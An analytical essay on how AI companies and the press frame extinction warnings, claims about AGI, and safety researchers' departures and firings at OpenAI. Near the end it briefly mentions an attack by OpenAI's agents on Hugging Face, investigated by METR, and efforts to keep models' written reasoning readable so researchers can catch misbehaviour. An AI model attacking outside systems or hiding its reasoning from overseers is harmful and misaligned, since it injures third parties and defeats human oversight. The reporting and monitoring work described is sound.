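Anthropic's sale of shares offers another way to test the claim that AI companies use fear to attract investors. If the claim is right, warnings about extinction should feature in Anthropic's pitch to investors. The list of risks in a prospectus will not help much, because lawyers include everything they can think of. Meetings with large investors would reveal more, because executives choose what to stress in them. If a company talked about extinction on television but only about its $30 trillion market in those meetings, it would be hard to accuse it of using extinction to sell shares, though it could be accused of telling each audience what suits the company.

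Researchers could also compare the date of every warning with the dates of product launches and funding rounds. The leading companies raise money and release models so often that almost any statement comes shortly before one or the other, so researchers would need to check whether warnings become more frequent before a funding round than at other times.

The strongest test of a company's motives is how it acts when caution hurts it and no other company joins in. Anthropic's six-week delay is a small example. If a rival released a much better model during such a delay and Anthropic still waited, its decision would be hard to explain as marketing, and the evaluators now working inside the company could confirm whether the delay was real. Supporting a law that hurt the company more than its competitors would be similar evidence.

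Some critics' objections depend little on whether AI company leaders are sincere. Ball already thinks the industry believes its own myth. Karpf objects to letting AI companies police themselves, and sincere leaders can also have too much power. Amodei partly agrees. He told CBS that it had always been strange for a private company to build this technology, that he was uncomfortable with it, and that he would accept some form of joint oversight by elected governments.

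## How claims about AGI are made and reported

Lab leaders' warnings about extinction mostly concern systems that nobody has built yet, so the warnings sound more urgent when those systems seem close. Executives usually convey how close they are by talking about AGI. A forecast can be true under one definition of AGI and false under another, and speakers often don't say which they mean.

### Competing definitions

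OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Anyone applying this definition has to decide which humans and which work count. A system that did all office work better than the staff could meet the definition if only computer work counts, but might not if the manual work of nurses, plumbers and builders is included.

Google DeepMind's 2023 paper replaced the single threshold with five levels, according to METR's summary. At the first level, "Emerging", a system does about as well as an unskilled person on non-physical tasks. A "Competent" system matches the median skilled adult, and the next three levels require performance in the top 10 percent, in the top 1 percent and better than everyone. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that the paper placed leading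 language models on the first level, while the second fits most earlier ideas of AGI. A company could therefore have cited DeepMind in 2023 for calling its chatbot an "Emerging AGI", and many readers would have overlooked the word "Emerging".

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to score how close an AI system is to AGI, which it defines as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Hendrycks and colleagues took ten abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence, including mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning and visual processing. They adapted tests that psychologists give to people and scored each ability out of 10 points. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 percent overall, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for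 long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience. Hendrycks and colleagues say the score measures human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI, so it does not predict how many jobs a system could do.

The total can also mislead. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights, because a system that retains nothing from one session to the next loses only 10 points for it. With perfect marks elsewhere, such a system would score 90 percent. It would not count as AGI, since the definition requires 100 percent, but "90 percent of the way to AGI" would still be a poor description of a system that needs retraining every session.

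OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft needed a definition of AGI because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording from 2019, when Microsoft became the preferred partner for selling OpenAI's "pre-AGI technologies". In December 2024, the news site The Information reported on an undisclosed 2023 agreement under which AGI would be achieved "only when" OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

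"Only when" makes the profit a necessary condition, not a full definition. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* described it as an addition to the requirement that the systems outperform humans at most commercially valuable work. Wiggers (2025), in *OpenAI is turning its attention to ‘superintelligence’*, shortened the definition to AI systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits, which would include a program for placing advertisements if it made that much.

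Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI, and Microsoft was reportedly worried that it would do so prematurely (Fortune, 2025). Under an agreement announced that month, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration, but the announcement did not explain what the experts would look for (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. In April 2026, the two companies agreed that these payments would instead run through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied.

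A hypothetical system shows how much these definitions differ. It does almost any computer-based job better than the people who now do it, but it forgets everything at the end of each task, and competition from equally good systems keeps its maker's profits small.

| Definition | Is the invented system AGI? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, counting only work at a computer | Yes |
| OpenAI's charter, counting all paid work | No, if most of that work is physical |
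| The profit condition in the 2023 contract, as reported | No |
| Google DeepMind's levels | "Competent" or higher, unless the tasks include learning on the job |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' score | No, because it can reach at most 90 percent |

Aguilera Briones applied a similar exercise to a real claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. Based on sources from 2024 and 2025, Aguilera Briones found that the claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It could not be settled under economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing workers, and it failed under the other kinds of definition that set a test. One person chose and scored all the definitions, so the exercise illustrates the disagreement but does not measure it. Aguilera Briones also argues that better AI will not necessarily end the dispute,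 because the definitions rest on different views of what matters in intelligence. That seems right for systems that meet some definitions and not others, though there would be much less to dispute about a system that met them all.

### Altman's changing claims

In September 2023, Altman wrote on Reddit that "AGI has been achieved internally". He soon edited the comment to say he was joking and that OpenAI would not announce AGI in a Reddit comment.

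In a January 2025 blog post quoted by Futurism, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was now confident it knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". This is different from saying that OpenAI had built AGI, and "traditionally" could refer to several definitions. Futurism noted that OpenAI had used an economic definition, while Altman had once described AGI as "magic intelligence in the sky". Later that month, rumours spread that OpenAI had already made the breakthrough in secret. Altman then told his followers on X that the company had not built AGI and that they should cut their expectations a hundredfold. Fortune (2025) traced the rumours partly to a post by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen about OpenAI's new reasoning models.

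In August 2025, after the release of GPT-5, Altman told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term" because different people used it to mean different things. Late that year he suggested retiring it. In the passage Windows Central printed, he complained that nobody had ever defined AGI and said, "my proposal is that we agree" that it "kinda went whooshing by". People could then say "okay, fine, we built AGIs" and move on to defining superintelligence. He proposed defining that as a system that could do a better job as president of the United States, or as head of a major company, than any person could even with AI's help. Windows Central's headline said Altman claimed AGI might already have whooshed by, which presented his suggestion about how to use a word as a report of an event.

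Early in 2026 Altman told Forbes, for a profile of him, that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he said he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that AGI would still take many medium-sized breakthroughs. TechYes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, which reproduces a short item from The Verge, gives both remarks. A reader who saw only the first would not know that Altman had withdrawn the claim before the profile appeared.

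Two statements Sam Altman made in July are hard to reconcile. He said on a podcast that AGI was "very close", according to 龙, in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. He also said that the singularity had arrived, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, explained as the point at which AI surpasses humans. Taken literally, the two statements imply that AI surpassed humans before reaching AGI. Altman may have used "singularity" to mean a period of rapid change already under way, but in that case readers can learn little from either term about what the machines can do.

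In August, Sam Altman told TIME that before the end of 2026 OpenAI would have a system that he would consider AGI. Mark Chen, the company's head of research, estimated that it had come about 80 percent of the way. The headline of TIME's interview, *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot* (Heath, 2026), did not mention AGI, but other outlets' headlines did. The headline of Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026) attributed the 80 percent estimate to Altman, although the first paragraph correctly attributed it to Chen. AInauten's *OpenAI Plans to Release Astra AGI System by the End Of 2026* passed on a Geeky Gadgets story that said OpenAI planned a release. By Infobae's account, Altman had said only that OpenAI would have such a system, and a company can have a system for months before releasing it. His phrase "that he would consider" also leaves it to him to judge whether the system is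 AGI.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in April 2026 that text models were "going to go to AGI", in an interview with Kantrowitz titled *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. He went further at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. He thought that people looking back in a couple of years would place the arrival of AGI around the time of the launch, and added that "it might be about this model".

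Brockman was predicting how people would later date the arrival of AGI, and he was more certain about the period than about the model. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes remarks from The New Stack in which he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

In the headline of *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, Live Science repeated that last remark and asked whether Astra had really demonstrated general intelligence. According to the summary underneath, OpenAI said that Astra brought humanity "to the threshold of AGI", which is a weaker claim because it implies that AGI has not yet been reached. The first paragraph described the AGI era as one in which AI can learn and reason like humans. That is a reasonable description, but it is not the charter's definition,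 and a system could fit it without doing most of the economy's work. Brockman's "might" and his imagined look back from the future appeared only in the third paragraph. The headline is fair to his closing words, but someone who read only the headline would think he was more certain than he was.

A headline from January 2025 was further from its source. Altman had told Bloomberg that AGI had "become a very sloppy term". He said that each of the five levels on OpenAI's scale of progress would count as AGI to some people, and that he hoped the levels would describe progress more specifically than asking whether a system was AGI. PYMNTS reported the interview under the headline "Sam Altman: OpenAI's New Model Passes AGI Threshold", although the article opened with his complaint about the term. The threshold seems to have been a score on the ARC-AGI challenge, a puzzle test that Altman mentioned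 later in the interview. The headline left out the test's name, which made a good score on puzzles look like the arrival of AGI.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, dates AGI much earlier. He said that "we got AGI when we started to have language", according to Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. He distinguishes how general a system is from how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were barely articulate but could attempt almost anything that someone put into words. On this view, AGI arrived years ago, and its arrival is little evidence of danger, since a system can be general and still bad at most things. Brockman and Agüera y Arcas could both appear in a list of executives who say AGI is here, but they disagree by several years about when it arrived.

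### What reporters can do with an undefined term

Reporters cannot settle the definition of AGI, but they can ask speakers how they are using the term. At the Astra briefing, someone asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. He answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Readers learned more from that answer than from his welcome to the AGI era, because it showed that he was not reporting a test result. Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term.

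When the speaker isn't available, a reporter can still point out what a claim leaves unspecified. Wiggers set the charter definition beside the reported profit threshold and noted that Altman had not specified which one his January 2025 post referred to. When OpenAI introduced its five-level scale in 2024, Goldman (2024) asked in the headline of *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* where AGI was on it. Infobae explained that Chen's 80 percent was an internal estimate and that no universal scale existed for measuring it. For a forecast with a date, such as Altman's, a reporter could usefully ask what the system will do by December that current systems cannot, and what result would show that the forecast was wrong.

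Naming the test is useful when a claim rests on a score. Live Science reported that Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, which measures how efficiently a system learns to handle unfamiliar, abstract environments. It explained that this run used special software to connect the model to the test, and that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the test's standard software. The higher score shows what Astra can do with tailored support, while the lower one is better for comparing it with rivals that lack that support. The test's organisers said that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, because closed puzzle environments leave out much of the complexity of the real world. Without these details, a reader might reasonably take the 99.9 percent score to mean that Astra had almost reached AGI.

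A reporter can also say what the speaker stands to gain. The Verge's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says 'we know how to build AGI'* explained in January 2025 that OpenAI's exclusive deals with Microsoft lasted until OpenAI declared AGI, so a looser definition might help it end them sooner, though the reported profit threshold could prevent that. Futurism observed that Altman's claim suited a company that was asking for ever more money and computing power. Forbes India's *Sam Altman* said that his predictions need to come true to justify OpenAI's valuation, but that he has no direct equity in the company.

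Information about a company's contracts can go out of date. After April 2026, a declaration of AGI no longer affected what OpenAI owed Microsoft, so a reporter who used the old contract to explain Brockman's September remarks would have misled readers. His remaining interest was the ordinary one of a company president launching a product. The change also made claims about AGI easier to make, because nobody outside OpenAI still had a contractual reason to challenge them.

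Finally, a reporter can quote people who dispute the definition of AGI as well as those who dispute that it has been achieved. Quiroz-Gutierrez's headline included an expert's objection that a security breach involving OpenAI's systems did not prove the singularity had arrived. Musser interviewed two researchers who had worked on AGI long before the companies adopted the term. Joscha Bach thought that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from much less reading, which today's models fail to do. Ben Goertzel had used Astra and found that it did only what he could do himself, but faster. By the charter's standard, doing a skilled person's work faster might qualify as AGI, so Goertzel's experience could support Brockman's claim as easily as undermine it. Readers can see this only if the reporter explains which standard each person is using.

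### "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" for AI. The order did not change the legal definition of AI, according to a November note by the law firm Arnold & Porter, so the same laws still applied to the same systems.

Unlike the competing definitions of AGI, the order's term "Super Intelligence" sets no standard that a system can fail, because it applies to all AI, including an agency's spam filter. The technical meaning of superintelligence is far more demanding. Altman's candidate definition, for example, would require a system to outdo any president or chief executive.

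The two senses now appear in the same news. Altman used the narrower one on 30 November when he called for limits on superintelligence, and NDTV Profit quoted him warning of systems "vastly beyond our understanding". Someone who had just read the federal term could take his proposal for a limit on all AI. The confusion can also make the technology seem safer than the warnings suggest. A person who hears that a benefits office has used "Super Intelligence" for months without incident may conclude that the technology lab leaders fear is already here and harmless. Reporters can avoid both mistakes by quoting the official term once, explaining that it means AI of any kind, and writing "AI" after that.

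## How the press framed the departures from OpenAI

When executives talk about extinction or AGI, reporters have to consider what the company might gain. A researcher who has just left looks like a better source, because they know the company from the inside and no longer have to promote it. But people leave jobs for many reasons, which they often keep private, so reporters may have to guess at part of the explanation. Well over a dozen people who worked on safety have left OpenAI since 2023, and reporters have explained their exits in very different ways.

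### The departures, 2023 to 2026

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and co-founder, was one of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman, and later said he regretted it. According to the AI newsletter Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, 95 percent of employees signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate Altman. Altman returned within days.

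Sutskever also led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Jan Leike. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023 to study how people could keep control of AI far more capable than themselves. One of its researchers, William Saunders, resigned in February 2024. In April, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on the team, over alleged leaks. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, quit the same month.

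Sutskever and Leike announced their exits on Tuesday 14 May. That Friday, Leike explained his reasons in a thread on X, and OpenAI confirmed that it had disbanded the Superalignment team. Vox then revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the clause allowing it. Before the end of May, the company dropped the promise from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it.

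On 4 June, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public about AI. Miles Brundage, who led a team preparing for AGI, left OpenAI in October 2024. Rosie Campbell, who had worked with him, and the safety researcher Steven Adler left soon afterwards. The researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned in February 2026, in the same week that Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic. At the start of October 2026, three weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, news broke that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

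### What became of Leike's thread

Leike made several separate complaints in his thread. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point. He wanted the company to put much more effort into preparing for the next generations of models, through work on security, monitoring, preparedness, safety, robustness against attack, alignment, confidentiality and the effects on society. His team had also sometimes been "struggling for compute", the computing power needed for AI research. Near the end he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

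The phrase "shiny products", which is short, vivid and accusatory, went into the headlines. Fortune published *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) on the day of the thread, and the article also quoted the phrase in its first sentence. AP opened its story with it too.

Outlets that reprinted AP's story chose their own headlines. SecurityWeek's *A Former OpenAI Leader Says Safety Has ‘Taken a Backseat’* also mentioned the shiny products. TribLIVE's *Former OpenAI leader* and The Western Journal's *A Former Leader at AI Giant Warns Safety Has Taken a 'Backseat'* left them out, so people who read only the headline learned that safety had lost out, but not to what. The Western Journal also changed "says" to "warns" and "OpenAI" to "AI Giant".

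The meaning of "safety" changed as news outlets covered Leike's complaint. Leike had criticized OpenAI's safety "culture and processes", meaning its internal habits and procedures. AP shortened this to "safety". A photograph caption in Newsday, which carried the AP story, changed it to "product safety", which suggests that ChatGPT was unsafe to use. The Milwaukee Independent's headline shifted the focus towards public safety and smarter-than-human machines. Leike did call building such machines dangerous, but his complaint was that OpenAI was not preparing well enough for future models.

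The two reports left out most of Leike's list of neglected work. AP mentioned "things like safety and analyzing the societal impacts", Goldman and Kahn omitted the list, and neither report mentioned computing power. That was a serious omission, because an outsider can't easily check whether safety culture has taken a back seat, but OpenAI had promised a measurable amount of computing power. When it set up the Superalignment team, it pledged 20 percent of the computing power it then had. *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024) reported the pledge in Fortune two days before Leike's thread, but Goldman and Kahn did not connect it with his resignation.

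Transformer reported Leike's complaint about computing power alongside OpenAI's promise to provide it. Saleem's *A Key OpenAI Executive Quits* put his struggle for computing power in the headline, ahead of his remark about "shiny products". In April 2026, Tech Brew summarised a New Yorker investigation which reported that Leike's team had received only about 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware. If that is right, the team got between a twentieth and a tenth of the 20 percent OpenAI had pledged, and the shortfall would have been Leike's most damaging point.

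Altman replied on the day of the thread that Leike was "right we have a lot more to do; we are committed to doing it", and promised a longer answer, which he and Greg Brockman posted that Saturday. They wrote that OpenAI needed to keep raising its safety work to match each new model, and that it was acceptable for this to delay releases, but they did not mention the 20 percent. The press could have asked them about it, but reporters who had reduced the thread to "shiny products" were left with a general accusation that Altman and Brockman could answer with a general assurance.

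### The frames of May 2024

Reports on the resignations used five main frames, often several in one article.

Some articles treated the departures as part of a corporate power struggle. Hetzner's headline called them a "leadership shakeup" and described Leike as another of Altman's "chiefs", and the article recounted the failed attempt to remove Altman. Samuel's Vox article, *Why the OpenAI Team In Charge of Safeguarding Humanity Imploded*, also made Altman the central figure, but because, according to its sources, safety-minded employees had gradually stopped trusting him. On this account, the power struggle was about safety, because employees who fear AGI need to trust whoever controls it.

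Lawfare, a site about law and national security, applied this reading to the board's fight with Altman in November 2023. Its article granted that the fight could have looked like "pure corporate politics" at the time, but argued that this view was harder to sustain after Leike and Kokotajlo had spoken.

Goldman and Kahn's report and AP's both framed the departures as a conflict between safety and products. This framing is easy to understand, but it assumes that a company must choose between the two. OpenAI argued that releasing products early makes AI safer, because people get used to the technology and find its flaws. Readers may reject that argument, but they would not learn of it from this framing. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* did explain it.

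Some coverage framed the departures as an exodus, treating each one mainly as part of a pattern. Transformer wrote that safety-minded employees "appear to be quitting in droves". Hetzner opened by asking whether OpenAI's safety team was gradually being hollowed out.

Coverage that framed OpenAI employees as silenced insiders drew on the company's exit agreements. Samuel explained that few employees would speak publicly, partly because refusing to sign the agreements could cost them millions of dollars. Samuel relied on an anonymous source for the central claim about lost trust.

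The doomsday frame came largely from social media, where people had been asking since November "What did Ilya see?" The joke implied that Sutskever had turned against Altman after seeing a terrifying breakthrough. Hetzner used the question as a subheading and mentioned a Reuters report about a secret project. Samuel rejected the theory, suggesting that the employees were more pessimistic about Altman than about technology.

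Robert Entman's four functions of a frame show how much two articles on the same events could differ. Axios and Transformer both quoted Leike on "shiny products" and computing power.

| Function | Axios | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the problem | Noisy exits have forced OpenAI's leaders to defend its record on safety | OpenAI is losing the employees who care most about safety |
| Naming the cause | Disagreement over a strategy of releasing products quickly | A loss of trust since the failed attempt to remove Altman |
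| Judging | Divided between Leike, OpenAI's leaders and critics of both | Mostly against OpenAI, whose safety-first culture is only "supposed" |
| Proposing a remedy | More safety work and, if necessary, later releases, as Altman and Brockman promised | A "safety-first AGI company", as Leike demanded |

Neither article proposed its own remedy, but each prominently featured someone else's. They also chose different background. Transformer described accusations that Altman had misled the board, which made the new departures look like further evidence against him. Axios described the history of "doomsday fears" in AI, then quoted the view that such scenarios flatter researchers while the real dangers are discrimination, scams and lost jobs.

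That objection is a reasonable reply to predictions of extinction but a poor one to Leike, whose list included security, monitoring and the effects on society. A company could neglect all of these even if AGI were impossible. Axios framed the thread as a doomsday warning, which made an objection to doomsday look like an objection to the thread. Axios ended by suggesting that the exits were at least as likely to be "the last gasp of dissent" as a sign of a larger divide, but the departures of the next two years count against that guess.

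### Counting an exodus

In May 2024 Transformer counted eight recent departures of people known for their concern about safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months* and Samuel's figures both give a count of at least seven. The Decoder's list omits Ryan Lowe, an alignment researcher who left in March. Deciding who belongs on such a list is difficult. O'Keefe, who is on both, worked on policy, so a list limited to technical researchers would have been shorter.

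Both lists also include Aschenbrenner and Izmailov, whom OpenAI had fired. In April, Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* had reported their case as a matter of leaks and internal politics, noting that Aschenbrenner was an ally of Sutskever. A month later, the lists counted both men as part of an exodus. Samuel's wording, that people had "either quit or been pushed out", covers firings, but Transformer's "quitting in droves" does not.

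A count of eight departures is hard to interpret without the size of the group. Losing eight people would be a collapse for a team of 20 but might be normal for a team of 200. Transformer reported that, leaving aside administrators and communications staff, only three of the ten people who had contributed to a December 2023 post about research grants were still at OpenAI. This figure has a clear total and period, about five months. But ten contributors to one post are a small and unusual group, and those who had left included the heads of nonprofit work and social impact, who were not safety researchers.

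The best-known figure came that August from Kokotajlo, who estimated in an interview for Fortune that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on AGI safety remained. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) described the loss in its headline as "nearly half", which is accurate (14 of 30 is 47 percent), and attributed the figure to a former researcher. The article named eight people who had left besides Sutskever and Leike, including John Schulman, another of OpenAI's founders.

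Kokotajlo knew the people involved, but he had left in April and was estimating from outside. He counted only employees who worked on the risks of future AGI, not those who made current models safer. Goldman pointed out that the two kinds of work overlap, because some of the best methods for controlling current models came from AGI safety researchers. It is also unclear how Kokotajlo classified people who had moved to other teams. Some former Superalignment members were doing similar work elsewhere in the company. His figure would be too high if he counted them as lost, and too low if he counted people who had switched to product work as still working on AGI safety.

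Goldman also gave no figure for departures from the rest of the company, so the estimate can't show that safety staff were leaving unusually fast. If a fifth of OpenAI's other researchers had left over the same months, a group of 30 would have lost 6 people on average, and a loss of 14 would be striking. If two-fifths had left, the average loss would have been 12, and the safety researchers would hardly stand out. The estimate can still show that OpenAI had far fewer experienced people working on safety, which would be worrying however many other staff left.

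Other reporters were less careful with the figure. In October, Meyer (2024) wrote in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that by August it had "become clear" that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had gone. Meyer thus presented Kokotajlo's estimate as established fact and broadened "AGI safety" to safety in general. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI* kept the attribution and the numbers, but its headline shifted the focus from staff losses to Kokotajlo's belief about how near AGI was.

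OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and that rigorous debate about risk was crucial. It did not dispute the estimate or offer its own. Fortune added the reply the day after publication, so the earliest readers saw Kokotajlo's side and the views of some well-known researchers who thought the fear of AGI was exaggerated, but not OpenAI's response.

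### Reasons for leaving

Kokotajlo told Goldman that the departures were not coordinated and that he could not speak for everyone's reasons. He suspected the others shared his view that OpenAI was close to AGI and unprepared for it. The public statements of people who left are more varied.

| Person | Left OpenAI | Reason given in public |
|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | February 2024 | None at first; later, that OpenAI put "shinier products" first |
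| Daniel Kokotajlo | April 2024 | Lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI |
| Ilya Sutskever | May 2024 | A new project that was personally meaningful to him |
| Jan Leike | May 2024 | Disagreement over priorities, with too little effort going into safety |
| John Schulman | August 2024 | A wish to concentrate on alignment, though he said OpenAI had supported that work |
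| Suchir Balaji | August 2024 | OpenAI's use of copyrighted data, and a belief that chatbots did more harm than good |
| Miles Brundage | October 2024 | Limits on what he could publish, and a wish for independence |
| Rosie Campbell | Late 2024 | Unease about changes at OpenAI, and a belief that she could do more outside it |
| Steven Adler | November 2024 | No single reason, but he said the pace of AI development terrified him |
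| Tom Cunningham | 2025 | A belief that OpenAI's economic research was turning into advocacy |
| Zoë Hitzig | February 2026 | The arrival of advertising in ChatGPT |
| David Robinson | October 2026 | A culture of moving fast and fixing problems afterwards |

Only Saunders, Kokotajlo, Leike and Robinson plainly blamed OpenAI's handling of the dangers of advanced AI. Balaji, Cunningham and Hitzig criticized the company over other issues. Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* drew on a Wired report about Cunningham's exit. The research in question was about AI's harm to the economy, but the headline could easily suggest a hidden danger to humanity.

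Sutskever's departure is the hardest to interpret. When he left, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". A month later he founded a company devoted to safe superintelligence. His praise may have been sincere or merely polite. Meyer included him and the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, in a string of departures, many of them described as "either explicitly or likely" related to OpenAI's changing stance on safety. By adding "or likely", a reporter can include people who had given no such reason.

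Meyer did the reverse with Brundage, who had given reasons. Brundage wrote that OpenAI had placed growing restrictions on his research, and that people often dismiss warnings from inside the industry as hype. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI. Meyer suggested that Brundage might also have left because he lost part of his team to a more senior hire, but acknowledged that Brundage had not mentioned this. That explanation is plausible too, but it has no more direct evidence behind it than Sutskever's supposed fears do. OpenAI wished Brundage well and said it was excited to learn from his work. It had offered him funding and early access to its models, but he hesitated to accept because doing so might compromise his independence.

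While OpenAI's exit agreements were in force, reporters could infer almost nothing from a departing employee's silence or friendly farewell, because someone with serious worries had a strong financial reason to say the same as someone with none. Kokotajlo gave up his equity so that he could speak. After OpenAI released former employees from the promise not to criticize it, silence became somewhat better evidence of contentment, though those who still held equity had a reason not to damage its value.

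The "right to warn" letter was aimed at the confidentiality rules that remained. Daring Fireball's *Open Letter From AI Researchers* (2024) reprinted a passage in which the signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak obligations to tell governments, and that employees were therefore among the few people who could hold the companies to account. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), the signatories asked companies not to retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". About half of them signed anonymously. Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed it.

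Journalists wanted to know what the dangers were. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signatories of the open letter accused OpenAI of recklessness without offering many details. *The Open Letter*, from CASMI, a research centre at Northwestern University, expressed disappointment that the letter discussed legal agreements instead of bias, misinformation or loss of control. The complaint is partly unfair, since people asking for permission to reveal confidential facts cannot reveal them in the request, but readers still had to take the accusation of recklessness on trust.

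The letter mentioned inequality, misinformation and loss of control in a single sentence that ended with the possibility of human extinction. VentureBeat printed the full text and put extinction in its headline. The public could therefore see the letter's request for changes to employment terms as either a legal quibble or an attempt to prevent extinction.

In October 2026, Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, published his reasons for leaving in The Atlantic. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reported that he began by admitting that such a resignation had become "something of a cliché", and that he described himself as joining "a parade of former colleagues". According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he wanted safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation, and objected to releasing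 systems and then strengthening their protections when problems appeared. OpenAI replied that it paused training or held back models when it needed to slow down.

Earlier in 2026, Altman had explained the departures by telling the New Yorker that his "vibes" did not fit much of traditional AI safety work. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* treated this as the full explanation. It may fairly describe how Altman and some researchers got on, but it reduces disagreements about computing power, publication and release dates to a clash of temperaments.

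### The firings of October 2026

The three researchers whom OpenAI fired had been arguing for outside scrutiny of its models. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator, when it investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Balesni was also involved in that investigation and was pressing AI companies to keep their models' reasoning readable. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it to catch misbehaviour, but newer designs might leave more of it unwritten. Wang had helped start the campaign for "pacing" AI development.

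The Wall Street Journal broke the news, and on 1 October OpenAI said that three people it did not name had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". That day, the headline of Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) gave a far more serious interpretation, in quotation marks, a week before any of the three gave a public account. "Whistleblower" usually means someone who reveals wrongdoing, but when the researchers spoke, they denied having revealed anything confidential.

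They published a letter and a series of posts on 8 October. OpenAI answered the next day with a longer statement. Three news agencies arranged these accounts differently.

AFP's report, in The Straits Times, began with the accusation that OpenAI had fired the researchers for warning about AI's dangers. OpenAI's explanation came in the seventh paragraph, after several quotations from the researchers. AP's report began with the company's version, that OpenAI "fired three safety researchers for a 'breach of trust'", and gave the accusation in the second half of the same sentence. Scripps News ran the report as *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, a headline closer to the researchers' version, since OpenAI denied that the firings had anything to do with a dispute over risks. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026)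 led with the company's defence but called the breach "alleged".

The difference between AFP and AP may have more to do with timing than with sympathy. AFP was reporting the letter, and for OpenAI's side it had only the company's older statement and part of a staff memo. AP was writing after OpenAI's new statement, and news agencies usually lead with the newest development. Still, the two reports left readers with different impressions of which side was making the accusations and which was responding.

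NPR's story, carried by KJZZ as *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, was the fullest of the three news reports. It opened with the researchers' concerns, reached OpenAI's denial in the third paragraph, and then gave each researcher's account of the firing. Balesni said he was told that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR and put nothing in writing. Wang said she was fired for accessing an executive's email, and that she had once needed the access for her work and had been unable to get it removed. AFP and AP left out the email, the detail that fits least well with a story about punishing safety advocates. NPR also noted that none of the three researchers had answered its interview requests and that METR had declined to comment.

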